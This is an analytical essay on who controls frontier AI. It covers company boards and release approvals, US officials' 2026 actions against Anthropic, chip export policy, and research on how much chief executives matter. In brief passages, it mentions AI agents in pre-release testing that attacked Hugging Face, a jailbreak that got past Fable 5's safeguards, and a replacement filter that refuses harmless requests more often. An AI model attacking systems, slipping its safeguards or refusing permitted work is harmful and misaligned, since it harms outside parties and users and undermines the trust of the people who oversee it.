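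Replacing someone also affects the two companies differently. If a successor would test for six weeks longer than the person they replace, testing lasts six weeks longer at the company with one decider but less than five days longer at the company that averages nine judgements. These differences show agent-sensitivity in its simplest form, before any rival or investor reacts.

Boards vote rather than average their members' preferences, but this matters less than whether the members decide independently. A majority vote on a length of time tends to settle on the middle member's preference, and with nine independent members the standard deviation of that preference is about 1.2 weeks. If eight members defer to the ninth, the ninth effectively decides alone.

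The assumption of independence is harder to defend. People who share training, friends and a theory of what AI will do tend to make the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between any two members' judgements, the formula becomes

*variance of the decision = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / n*

Only the second term shrinks as the group grows. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of nine people has a variance of 4.5 + 0.5, or 5, and a standard deviation of about 2.2 weeks. Averaging two independent people would reduce the variance more. Adding another thousand members would lower the standard deviation only to about 2.1 weeks.

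ρ is probably high for Anthropic's founders, though nobody has measured it for any AI company's leadership. All seven worked at OpenAI before starting the company together, and two are siblings. Replacing one founder with another might change little compared with replacing all seven with people from a different professional world. The trustees come from global health, national security, central banking and physics, so their errors may be less alike. But they influence release decisions only indirectly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the S-1, the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management.

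### One approval or several

Many important decisions in AI are choices between going ahead and stopping, so decision-makers can't average their answers. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, compares a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval at each of several levels, with a polyarchy, in which any one of several decision-makers can approve it alone. If two people each independently approve a project with probability *p*, a hierarchy approves it with probability *p*² and a polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)².

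Suppose two reviewers each independently approve 80 per cent of safe models and 30 per cent of dangerous ones. A company that needs both approvals releases 64 per cent of the safe models and 9 per cent of the dangerous ones. If one approval is enough, it releases 96 per cent and 51 per cent. Sah and Stiglitz showed that the better structure depends on how common bad projects are and on how the harm from accepting one compares with the loss from rejecting a good one. Extra approvals make sense if releasing a dangerous model would do far more harm than delaying a safe one.

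A company can organise itself as a hierarchy, but the industry as a whole is a polyarchy, because each developer can release a model without the others' consent. If six companies each have a model with the same dangerous capability, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly releasing it, the chance that at least one does so is 47 per cent. If every company required a second, equally reliable and independent approval, that chance would fall to about 6 per cent.

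Where one approval is enough for a release, a single executive has far more power to cause it than to prevent it. With the same numbers, putting someone who would never approve the release in charge of one of the six companies lowers the chance of release only from 47 to 41 per cent, while putting someone there who would always approve it raises the chance to 100 per cent. The calculation leaves out imitation and government intervention, either of which could make one company's refusal have a larger effect.

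### Who inside can say no

Voting rights show who can replace the chief executive, which is a slow way to stop a release. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask more directly who inside a company can stop the training or deployment of a frontier system, or an agent already running. They do not count the power to recommend a stop, request a delay or publish concerns. They also ask what would trigger the decision, whether it would hold if competitors carried on, and who is accountable for a decision to proceed.

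A satisfactory answer names a person rather than a committee or job title, gives the date the arrangement took effect, and includes a number outsiders can check, such as how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. It also identifies a stop mechanism that somebody has used or tested under independent observation, or states that nobody has done either. This last requirement reflects the experience of bank supervisors. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about it for years, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them an interest in companies keeping such records but does not make the questions less useful.

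Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Stokel-Walker reports that the Safety and Security Committee, which sits within OpenAI's non-profit foundation, can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee has this power under a memorandum that OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general in October 2025. Its chair, Zico Kolter, serves on the foundation's board but not on the company's.

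That gives a date and, if a committee with a named chair counts, something close to a name. It does not give a number or a tested stop, since a memorandum can grant a power but cannot show that anyone has used it. To pass, OpenAI would have to publish how many releases the committee had reviewed, changed or stopped, even if it had stopped none. The power to halt releases also does not cover testing before release, which is the stage the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were in.

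Anthropic has been vaguer in public about who could stop a training run or a release if Amodei wanted to go ahead. Amodei himself can presumably stop either. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus explicitly requiring such a decision to go to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The charter in force before the flotation also required Anthropic to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. If there was time, the trustees could then try to prevent the action through the directors they had elected.

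Neither company has given a complete answer by the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues. Each chief executive probably makes most decisions unopposed because those decisions never reach anyone who could say no.

### Whether control by one person makes a company less safe

Some people who worry about the dangers of AI argue that developers under one person's control are more variable and worse on safety. They usually contrast Meta, xAI and DeepSeek with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This ranking has some outside support. In its July 2025 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, gave its three best grades to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

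If a reckless leader can do more damage than a careful one can undo, as in the example of the six companies, wide variation among leaders is dangerous even when the average leader is sensible, and committees are safer because they reduce that variation. One reply is that the variation is worth having if the industry is heading for disaster anyway, since only an unusual leader would break from the others. Which view is right depends on how bad the default course is and whether one company can achieve anything by departing from it.

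The evidence is thin because there are only six companies. If control had nothing to do with safety, the three companies under one person's control would fill the bottom three places by chance one time in 20. That figure is less persuasive because people noticed the pattern before they proposed the explanation, and they had some freedom in sorting the companies. Two founders who agree can control Alphabet, and four can direct a majority of Anthropic's general votes, so the line between individual and shared control could be drawn elsewhere. The groups also differ in other ways. Meta and DeepSeek have released models for anyone to download, xAI and DeepSeek entered late and had to catch up, and DeepSeek operates under Chinese law.

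Even if the ranking is right, three companies that all do badly suggest a lower average, not greater variability. Evidence of greater variability would have to include some developers under one person's control that are much more careful than the rest, and none of the three is a good example.

Selection may explain the lower average. Someone who starts a rocket company or stakes a fortune on a new line of business probably tolerates more risk than most people, and may also insist on keeping the votes. In that case, risk tolerance would explain both the voting shares and the weak safety record. Giving the votes to a committee might then not help much if the founder had already hired people of similar temperament. But a founder with a majority can still continue a risky policy after the directors come to oppose it. Selection and control could both contribute, and six companies are too few to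 separate their effects.

Formal control shows who can decide, but not whether the decision has any effect. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and did so, but he was back within days. A researcher with no vote can also persuade the chief executive to drop a project. Musk holds 82 per cent of the votes, so he could order his AI division to stop training new models for six months and no other shareholder could outvote him. But his share of the votes doesn't show whether that order would delay the arrival of more capable models by six months, by a week, or not at all because another developer would release them anyway.

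## What government officials can change on their own

Musk could halt AI training at one company because he controls its votes. Howard Lutnick, the US secretary of commerce, holds no post at Anthropic, but on June 12, 2026 he got the company to withdraw its two most capable models from all customers worldwide with a letter. It arrived just after 5 p.m., and Anthropic had switched the models off by 10 p.m.

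Lutnick did not need a new law. Legislatures often give one office a broad power over trade, defence or public spending and let the officeholder decide when to use it. Several of these powers apply to AI companies.

| Power | Who can use it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring a licence for particular exports | Secretary of commerce | The president, courts, Congress |
| Excluding a supplier as a security risk | Secretary of war | The president, courts, Congress |
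| Setting the terms of a government contract | The department that is buying | The president, Congress, sometimes courts |
| Vetoing a bill | A governor or president | Usually two-thirds of both legislative houses |

Most of these powers predate frontier AI. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence, and has done so fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. When an official applies an old power to a new technology, nobody knows how far the power extends until a court or Congress settles it, and until then the official's own interpretation usually stands.

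### The removal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of vetted organisations, to help them find flaws in their own software. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the jailbreak with White House officials on June 11, during a call he had scheduled about something else. They sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

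Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other officials met the next morning, and several of them then argued with Amodei over three phone calls. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) gives two incompatible accounts of what they asked for. A senior White House official said they had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate, while a person close to the company said the officials had set a 90-minute deadline and given no details of the threat.

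Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreign nationals living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said that Lutnick acted at Trump's direction. The official also said that when Amodei called to say the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

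The government let selected American organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned to the public on July 1. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) gives the time between the models' removal and the end of the controls as 18 days, while other accounts give 20.

Trump could have stopped the order at any time, and a court might have, because its legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued, but a lawsuit seldom gets far in 18 days. An official can still get what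 he wants from a legally weak order if the company complies before a judge rules.

Lutnick was probably dispensable, since almost any commerce secretary given that instruction by the president would have signed the letter or resigned. It is harder to say how much depended on Trump and Bessent. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, was pressing for emergency export controls on Anthropic before Fable came out. Some restriction might therefore have come without Jassy's call.

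Different officials might well have chosen a milder response. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration of an attack that the Amazon researchers had obtained from Fable. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but cybersecurity experts also told the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. Officials who gave this evidence more weight could have demanded a fix while Fable stayed online, or set the same requirement for every company.

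The removal had few effects after July, but the settlement may last. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. It also promised government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The June order came during another dispute. US defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause.

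Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Federal judge Rita Lin later observed that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security. Her ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), gives the fullest public account of the dispute.

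Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military, and designated it a security risk under two procurement laws.

The courts have undone some of this. In March, Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court, and in August she struck down Trump's ban, the contractor boycott and one of the two designations as unlawful retaliation for criticising the government. But an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation in September by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed as open in November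 (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to grant the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The panel split 2–1, so the outcome also depended on which three judges heard the case. Trump had appointed both judges in the majority. At the hearing, they questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

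Hegseth's job explains his demand for the clause better than his personality does. Few defence ministers would like a supplier to decide which lawful operations its product may support. The department was also free to buy elsewhere, as Lin accepted. By May 1 it had agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to use their AI on classified networks for lawful operations, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

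The punishment seems to have depended more on Hegseth himself. Another secretary could have let the contract end, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the department to a different supplier. The government had never before applied such a label to an American company. Its only written justification was a four-page memorandum, which an under secretary produced after two of the three measures Anthropic challenged. Some of Hegseth's colleagues were more willing to deal with the company. Wiles and Bessent met Amodei in April, while the government was fighting Anthropic in court, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed. But neither was in line for Hegseth's job, and a milder secretary would still have served a president who had denounced the company.

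The decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk may have owed a good deal to Hegseth being secretary in February 2026, but later secretaries will have the same power if the September ruling stands. The majority held that a supplier can be a supply chain risk without bad intent, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, as every other developer does with its own models. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

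### Chip exports to China

Officials have reversed policy most often on the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI. In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited exports of these chips to most of the world. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May that it would rescind the rule, and did not enforce it.

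Policy towards China changed direction twice within a year. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits. In July, after Jensen Huang made his case to Trump, Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licences. Trump said in August that the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales. In December he agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a far more powerful chip, in return for 25 per cent. The Commerce Department wrote the new policy into its rules in January 2026.

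Congress could have blocked these sales by statute but did not in 2025. The Chinese government could make them pointless, and in the summer of 2025 it discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

Kamala Harris, who would likely have been president had Trump lost in 2024, would probably have made different decisions about chip exports. She had been vice-president in an administration that repeatedly tightened chip controls from 2022 onwards. It is hard to imagine her allowing H200 sales to China for a share of the proceeds, an idea that some Republicans in Congress also disliked. But the person in office doesn't explain everything, because Trump both imposed the H20 restriction and dropped it three months later. Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need and China dominates. Any president would have felt that pressure, but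 not all would have responded by allowing chip sales.

The two kinds of decision also differ in how long their effects last. A new president can withdraw export licences in a day, but chips already delivered keep working in Chinese data centres for years.

### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and the computing power used to train them, so it might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. The legislature could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it had not overridden a governor in more than forty years.

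Newsom had been under heavy pressure. OpenAI, Google, Meta and prominent Democrats in Congress such as Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill. Anthropic gave it qualified support after amendments, and Musk endorsed it. If Newsom had left office, the decision would have passed to Lieutenant Governor Eleni Kounalakis. She is also a Democrat, and the state relies on technology companies for much of its tax revenue, so she might have vetoed the bill too.

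But most Democrats in the legislature faced the same lobbyists and voted for the bill. Their votes are weaker evidence than they seem, because a legislator who expects a veto can please a bill's supporters at little political risk. Even so, the governor probably had enough freedom for personal judgement to matter.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a bill from the same senator, Scott Wiener. It reversed part of the veto's effect by restoring the duty to publish safety plans, but it left out the ban, which would have limited what companies could release. California still had no such ban in December 2026, more than two years after the veto.

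### Pressures that outlast the officials

A sceptic could reply that officials change but their problems stay the same. Every American president competes with China, hears from the same companies, answers to the same courts and takes advice from the same agencies. Trump's record supports this. His administration boasted of leaving the industry alone, but he set up the voluntary federal review of June 2026 in response to models that could find and exploit software flaws. He had revoked Biden's requirements for developers, yet ended up with a policy fairly close to them.

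Agency staff are another source of continuity. In June the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, rejected Anthropic's first repairs. The models returned only after several agency heads had approved later ones. In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

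Almost any NSA director would worry about AI that can break codes, so that request probably depended little on who held the job. It also had less force than Lutnick's letter, which threatened criminal penalties. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards.

The reply is weaker where the same pressure can justify opposite choices. Competition with China kept both administrations interested in chip exports, but it didn't determine whether they would allow them. Biden's officials cited it as a reason to withhold chips, while defenders of the sales argued that China should depend on American chips instead of building up its own suppliers.

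Courts and lobbying are also incomplete checks on officials. Lin's final ruling came six months after the measures it struck down. In April, the Washington court refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing because it did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. Lobbying can depend on who has access to officials. Huang had access to Trump, and Jassy happened to have a call scheduled.

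These constraints seem to lead successive officials to agree on which problems need attention. They do much less to limit which company an official singles out, how harshly the official treats it, and in which week. In June, those choices determined whether the public had access to the most capable model on the market.

### How few people decide in Beijing

China's leaders face fewer formal obstacles. Xi Jinping heads the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body. Chinese companies cannot ask an independent court to strike down an order from the leadership. Regulators also require a security assessment and registration before a company offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, a checkpoint the US government lacks.

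Little is publicly known about who uses these powers over AI or how much debate comes first. The party publishes short, approved accounts of its meetings, but the real discussion may take place beforehand. In 2023 it set up a Central Science and Technology Commission to direct science and technology policy, but did not publish a full list of members. The best-known evidence of a personal decision about a technology company is a November 2020 report in the *Wall Street Journal*. Citing unnamed officials, the newspaper reported that Xi himself had stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, the financial company founded by Jack Ma, days before trading was due to start.

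One anonymously sourced report about a financial company is weak evidence. It is reasonable to think that a handful of people could redirect Chinese AI policy. But it is close to guesswork whether another member of the Standing Committee would redirect it differently from Xi, since all of them rose through the same party and none can safely disagree with him in public.

### Binding every company at once

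An official can include every AI company in the same request or rule, whereas an executive who wants the whole industry to change course has to persuade competitors. In late June, while Anthropic's models were still restricted, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, as Sobhan (2026) notes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Amodei could hardly have persuaded Altman to limit the release that way. Mayer Brown's lawyers add that the Commerce Department could publish a technical threshold and require licences for every model above it, again without a new statute.

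In the earlier example of six companies, putting someone who would never approve a dangerous release in charge of one company lowered the chance of such a release only from 47 to 41 per cent. If an official instead reviews every release and stops half of the dangerous ones, the chance falls to 26 per cent. It goes back up to 47 per cent if the official's successor stops none. Replacing the official therefore changes the risk by 21 percentage points, compared with six for replacing the executive.

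This advantage applies only to companies in the official's own country. If one of the six companies is elsewhere, as DeepSeek is, the same official lowers the chance only to 30 per cent. Officials are also better placed to stop things than to do them well. Lutnick could take Fable away from its users in an evening, but he had to rely on Anthropic's engineers to build a better filter.

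## How much chief executives have been found to matter

Chief executives, unlike officials, run the organisations that build the models. Management researchers have tried for more than 50 years to measure how much it matters who holds the job. Their usual measure is the CEO effect, the share of the variation in company results that they statistically attribute to who is chief executive. Most estimates are near 15 per cent, but researchers still disagree about how much of that is luck.

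### Splitting up company results

To estimate the effect, researchers collect many years of results from hundreds of companies, most often return on assets, which is a company's profit as a percentage of the value of what it owns. They subtract in turn the variation that comes from good and bad years for the whole economy, from some industries earning more than others, and from some companies beating their own industry year after year. They then see how much of the remaining variation lines up with changes of chief executive. If a company earns 6 per cent a year under one leader and 10 per cent under the next, and neither the economy nor the industry accounts for the rise, researchers attribute it to the second leader.

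Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor introduced the method in *Leadership and Organizational Performance* (1972), a study of 167 large American corporations from 1946 to 1965. Leadership accounted for 14.5 per cent of the variation in profit margins, industry for 28.5 per cent and the company for about 23 per cent. Leadership accounted for only 6.5 per cent of the variation in sales, partly because big companies sell more than small ones whoever runs them. Many scholars cited the study as evidence that leaders hardly matter. Thomas (1988), who studied large British retailers, argued that it showed the opposite. Both readings are consistent with the results. Industry and company together explain about three and a half times as much of the variation in profit margins as leadership does, but a board can replace its chief executive far more easily than it can change its industry.

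A later study by Craig Crossland and Donald Hambrick gave similar results. They attributed 3.6 per cent of the variation to the year, 11.8 per cent to industry, 19.1 per cent to the company and 13.4 per cent to the chief executive, with almost half unexplained. *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) treats these figures as typical. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) found that the chief executive's effect had grown in the United States over several decades.

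These figures depend on the order in which researchers count the effects of the company and the chief executive. When one person has run a company for most of the period, the two records are nearly identical, and the results they share are attributed to whichever is counted first. Quigley and Graffin got a CEO effect of 18.0 per cent when they counted the chief executive last, and 52.8 per cent when they counted the chief executive first. Counting the chief executive last is the cautious choice, but it tends to credit a founder's achievements to the company.

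The studies have to leave out companies that had only one chief executive throughout the period, because the leader's effect can't be separated from the firm's. Most such samples would exclude Nvidia, which Jensen Huang ran for 33 years, and Anthropic, whose only chief executive has been Dario Amodei. The studies therefore provide the least evidence about the kind of leader people usually have in mind when they call AI dependent on individuals.

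### Why short tenures make luck look like leadership

Imagine a company that sets its return each year by rolling a die, so that no leader can affect it. Over 12 years, two chief executives who serve six years each will have slightly different averages, and the method will typically attribute about 9 per cent of the variation to them. With six chief executives who serve two years each, the figure rises to 45 per cent, because the average of two rolls is often far from the average of all 12. With a new chief executive every year it reaches 100 per cent, since each leader's average is simply that year's roll. For *k* chief executives over *n* years,

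*share attributed to leaders by chance = (k − 1) / (n − 1)*

Markus Fitza tested for this problem in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* (2014). Using data on 1,425 American companies from 1993 to 2012, he measured a CEO effect of 17.7 per cent. He then replaced the real results with random numbers, keeping every company, industry and term of office the same, and still measured an average effect of 13.3 per cent. He concluded that only 3.9 to 5.0 per cent was clearly more than chance.

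Quigley and Graffin replied that researchers can correct for this. They found a CEO effect of 11.0 per cent in random numbers, the same figure that the die-rolling arithmetic predicts for their sample of 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies over 20,348 company-years. A standard adjustment for the number of categories reduced the effect in the random data to zero, but reduced the effect in the real data only from 18.0 to 13.0 per cent. They then used multilevel modelling, which allows for how widely the averages of short tenures scatter by chance, and found a CEO effect of 21.8 per cent in the real data and 0.1 per cent in the random data.

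Their estimates imply that a chief executive one standard deviation better than the company's norm adds about 3.7 percentage points to return on assets, in a sample where the average return was 4.6 per cent. If chief executives accounted for only 3.9 per cent of the variation, the bottom of Fitza's range, the same difference would add about 1.5 points, so even a small share of the variation can be worth a lot of money.

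Neither correction accounts for luck that lasts as long as a tenure. A new chief executive may launch a product that the previous one developed, or spend years dealing with a predecessor's mistakes. Quigley and Graffin concede this, but expect good and bad luck to cancel out over many chief executives. Luck would cancel out in an average, but the CEO effect is based on variance. If luck is independent of ability, it spreads leaders' records further apart overall, even though it moves some closer to the middle, so it inflates the effect. Fitza (2017) reports in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method researchers use. Fitza seems to have the better argument on this point, though nobody knows how much of a typical company's luck lasts for years.

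### Moves, deaths and hospital stays

Even a perfect correction for luck wouldn't show that executives cause their companies' results, because boards choose leaders to suit their plans and good executives can choose healthy companies. Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar partly addressed this problem in *Managing with Style* (2003) by following several hundred top managers who had each worked for at least two large American companies. Managers who bought many other businesses at one company tended to do so at the next, and habits in borrowing and cost-cutting also carried over.

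But a company that has already decided to buy its rivals may hire somebody known for acquisitions. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce tested this in *Managers with and without Style* (2013) by studying chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to the business, such as death or illness. Company policies changed no more than usual after these departures. This suggests that boards often choose a policy along with the person. If so, the person is dispensable in Greenstein's sense.

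Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon used Danish records to study the effects of events that no board had planned. In one study, profitability fell after a chief executive or a member of their close family died. In another, *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), profitability and investment fell when chief executives went into hospital, but hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect. The falls were larger in growing companies and in industries that rely heavily on skilled staff, and frontier AI fits both descriptions. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle, using American data on 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other top managers, also found that the other managers mattered less than chief executives, though they did matter.

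The Danish results are the best causal evidence that chief executives affect profits, but most of the companies were small. The results also show the effect of a leader's absence during a hospital stay, whereas agent-sensitivity depends on how the leader compares with the likely replacement. A company may suffer badly for a month without its chief executive and do just as well a year later under someone else.

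### Powerful chief executives

If one person's decisions are more erratic than a group's, companies with powerful chief executives should have more variable results. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, tested this on large American companies. They counted a chief executive as more powerful if he or she had founded the company, was the only insider on the board, or was also chairman and president. Each of the three was associated with more variable stock returns.

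Causation could run the other way, because founders may be more common in volatile businesses. After further tests, the three economists concluded that power was affecting performance. Their result gives some support to the claim that AI companies controlled by one person are more variable, but only for financial results, since a volatile share price is weak evidence of how carefully a company tests its models.

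### Managerial discretion

The CEO effect is an average over companies as different as gas utilities and film studios. In *Managerial Discretion* (1987), Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein argued that the effect should be larger where executives have more discretion. In their account, discretion is wider in industries where products can differ a great deal, demand is growing and nobody is sure what works. It is narrower where regulators, heavy fixed investment, or a few powerful customers or suppliers limit the options. It is also narrower in large, old companies, whose settled habits are hard to change. Finally, it depends on the executive, since one person may notice an option, or persuade others to accept it, where another would not.

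In *Assessing Managerial Discretion Across Industries* (1995), Hambrick and Eric Abrahamson had academics and stock analysts rate how much freedom executives have in different industries. Computing and software were rated at or near the top, and industries such as natural gas near the bottom. The theory also has some support across countries. Crossland and Hambrick found larger CEO effects in the United States than in Germany or Japan, where banks, employees or other companies have traditionally had more say over executives' decisions.

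Frontier AI would score high on most of these features. Demand is growing quickly, research spending is enormous, the law leaves most decisions to the company, and several founders are still in charge. But a frontier AI company's physical needs make it look more like a utility than like the software companies that analysts rated in the 1990s, which needed little more than offices, computers and programmers. It also needs data centres, which it has to plan and pay for years ahead, and it buys most of its chips from very few suppliers.

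An AI chief executive probably has as much discretion as any software executive over how a model behaves, what it refuses to do and who may inspect it. But the same person may have less discretion than the industry's ranking suggests over how much computing power the company uses next year, because earlier contracts have settled much of that amount.

### Nvidia's share price in November 2026

Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips.

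| Date | News | Nvidia shares | Other chipmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Huang resigns | −4.3% | |
| November 16 | Report that the board is not considering his return | −4.1% | AMD −5.6%; Intel and Micron down more than 6% |
| November 20 | Reports of a regulator's inquiry into Nvidia's accounting | −14.0% | AMD, Micron and Broadcom down more than 10% |
| November 23 | Huang returns | +31.5% | AMD +6.9%; Intel +16.3%; Micron about +19% |

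Nvidia's market value changed much less when Jensen Huang resigned than when he was reinstated, so the gain in the last row can't be taken simply as his worth to shareholders. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026) reports that the company gained nearly a trillion dollars in a day, the largest one-day rise in any company's market value. AiSeek's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026) reports that the shares closed only 4.3 per cent lower on the day he resigned.

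Investors may have expected him to go, because the scandal had been public for several days. They may also have expected somebody to bring him back. d'Assier (2026), in *Jensen Huang and the founder put*, suggests that investors misprice the risk of losing a key person because they have learned to expect intervention. A price moves only by the part of the news that nobody anticipated:

*jump on his return = (1 − p) × (value with Huang − value without him)*

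where *p* is the probability that investors already gave to his return. If they thought it 40 per cent likely, the jump reveals 60 per cent of the difference they believed he made. Nobody observed *p*, and it must have changed from day to day.

Much of the fall between the two dates had other causes. Nvidia had been losing value since October 6, a month before the scandal. On November 16, AMD, Intel and Micron, which had not lost their leaders, fell further than Nvidia (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings*, 2026). The worst day followed reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining Nvidia's accounts (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens*, 2026). Chittum (2026), in *A selloff, a POTUS, or a recession*, asks whether wider market trouble had simply given Huang's supporters a reason to bring him back.

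Researchers who study share prices normally account for such causes by subtracting the price changes of comparable companies on the same day. Subtracting AMD's rise on November 23 leaves about 25 percentage points of Nvidia's rise that could be attributed to Huang. But CoreWeave, a cloud company that runs on Nvidia's chips, rose 22 per cent, and subtracting that leaves nine. Neither comparison isolates Huang's effect, because the news about him also affected AMD and CoreWeave. The news also came with evidence that a president would step in to help Nvidia, which investors would value whoever ran the company.

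Kress's 11 days in charge of Nvidia are a different kind of evidence, because she actually replaced Huang and had her own views. Nvidia has supported many of its customers by investing in them, guaranteeing their debts or promising to rent computing capacity from them. Gao and Cheng (2026), in *从黄仁勋复职到“马斯克溢价”*, put this support at more than $228 billion and report that Kress wanted to be more selective about helping smaller cloud companies. The analyst Kathleen Brooks, quoted in Condon (2026), *Nvidia’s comeback bet*, expected "more of the same" from Huang. If both accounts are right, Kress and Huang would have run Nvidia differently, which could affect how fast the industry builds data centres. But Kress had only signalled a change, and a permanent successor might have disagreed with her.

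Elon Musk, one of Huang's supporters, wrote that many of Nvidia's supply deals rested on a handshake with Huang and that some would collapse without him. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, who studies leadership at Yale, told Condon that there was no reason to do business that way, and called it "absurd" that Huang had 60 direct reports. Musk and Sonnenfeld could both be right, because an executive who keeps agreements in his head becomes hard to replace. The economist Chen Yongwei told Gao and Cheng something similar, that the more capable a leader is, the fewer chances others get to prove they could do the job.

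A change in share price reflects how investors expect a new leader to affect future profits, and they can be wrong. Nvidia's accounts can't yet show what effect its change of chief executive had. The company announced record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion while Kress was in charge, but Hanson (2026), in *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*, points out that the quarter had ended on October 25, when Huang was still chief executive.

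### A company's profit and an industry's path

Nearly all of this research measures profit, share prices or ordinary business policies. Some researchers have applied the method to corporate social responsibility, which depends more directly on an executive's own choices. Nobody could currently do the same for AI safety, because there are few frontier companies, they seldom change chief executives, and there is no agreed yearly measure of their safety. An executive who delays a dangerous model may look bad in the existing data, because the delay costs money and the accounts don't record any accident it prevented.

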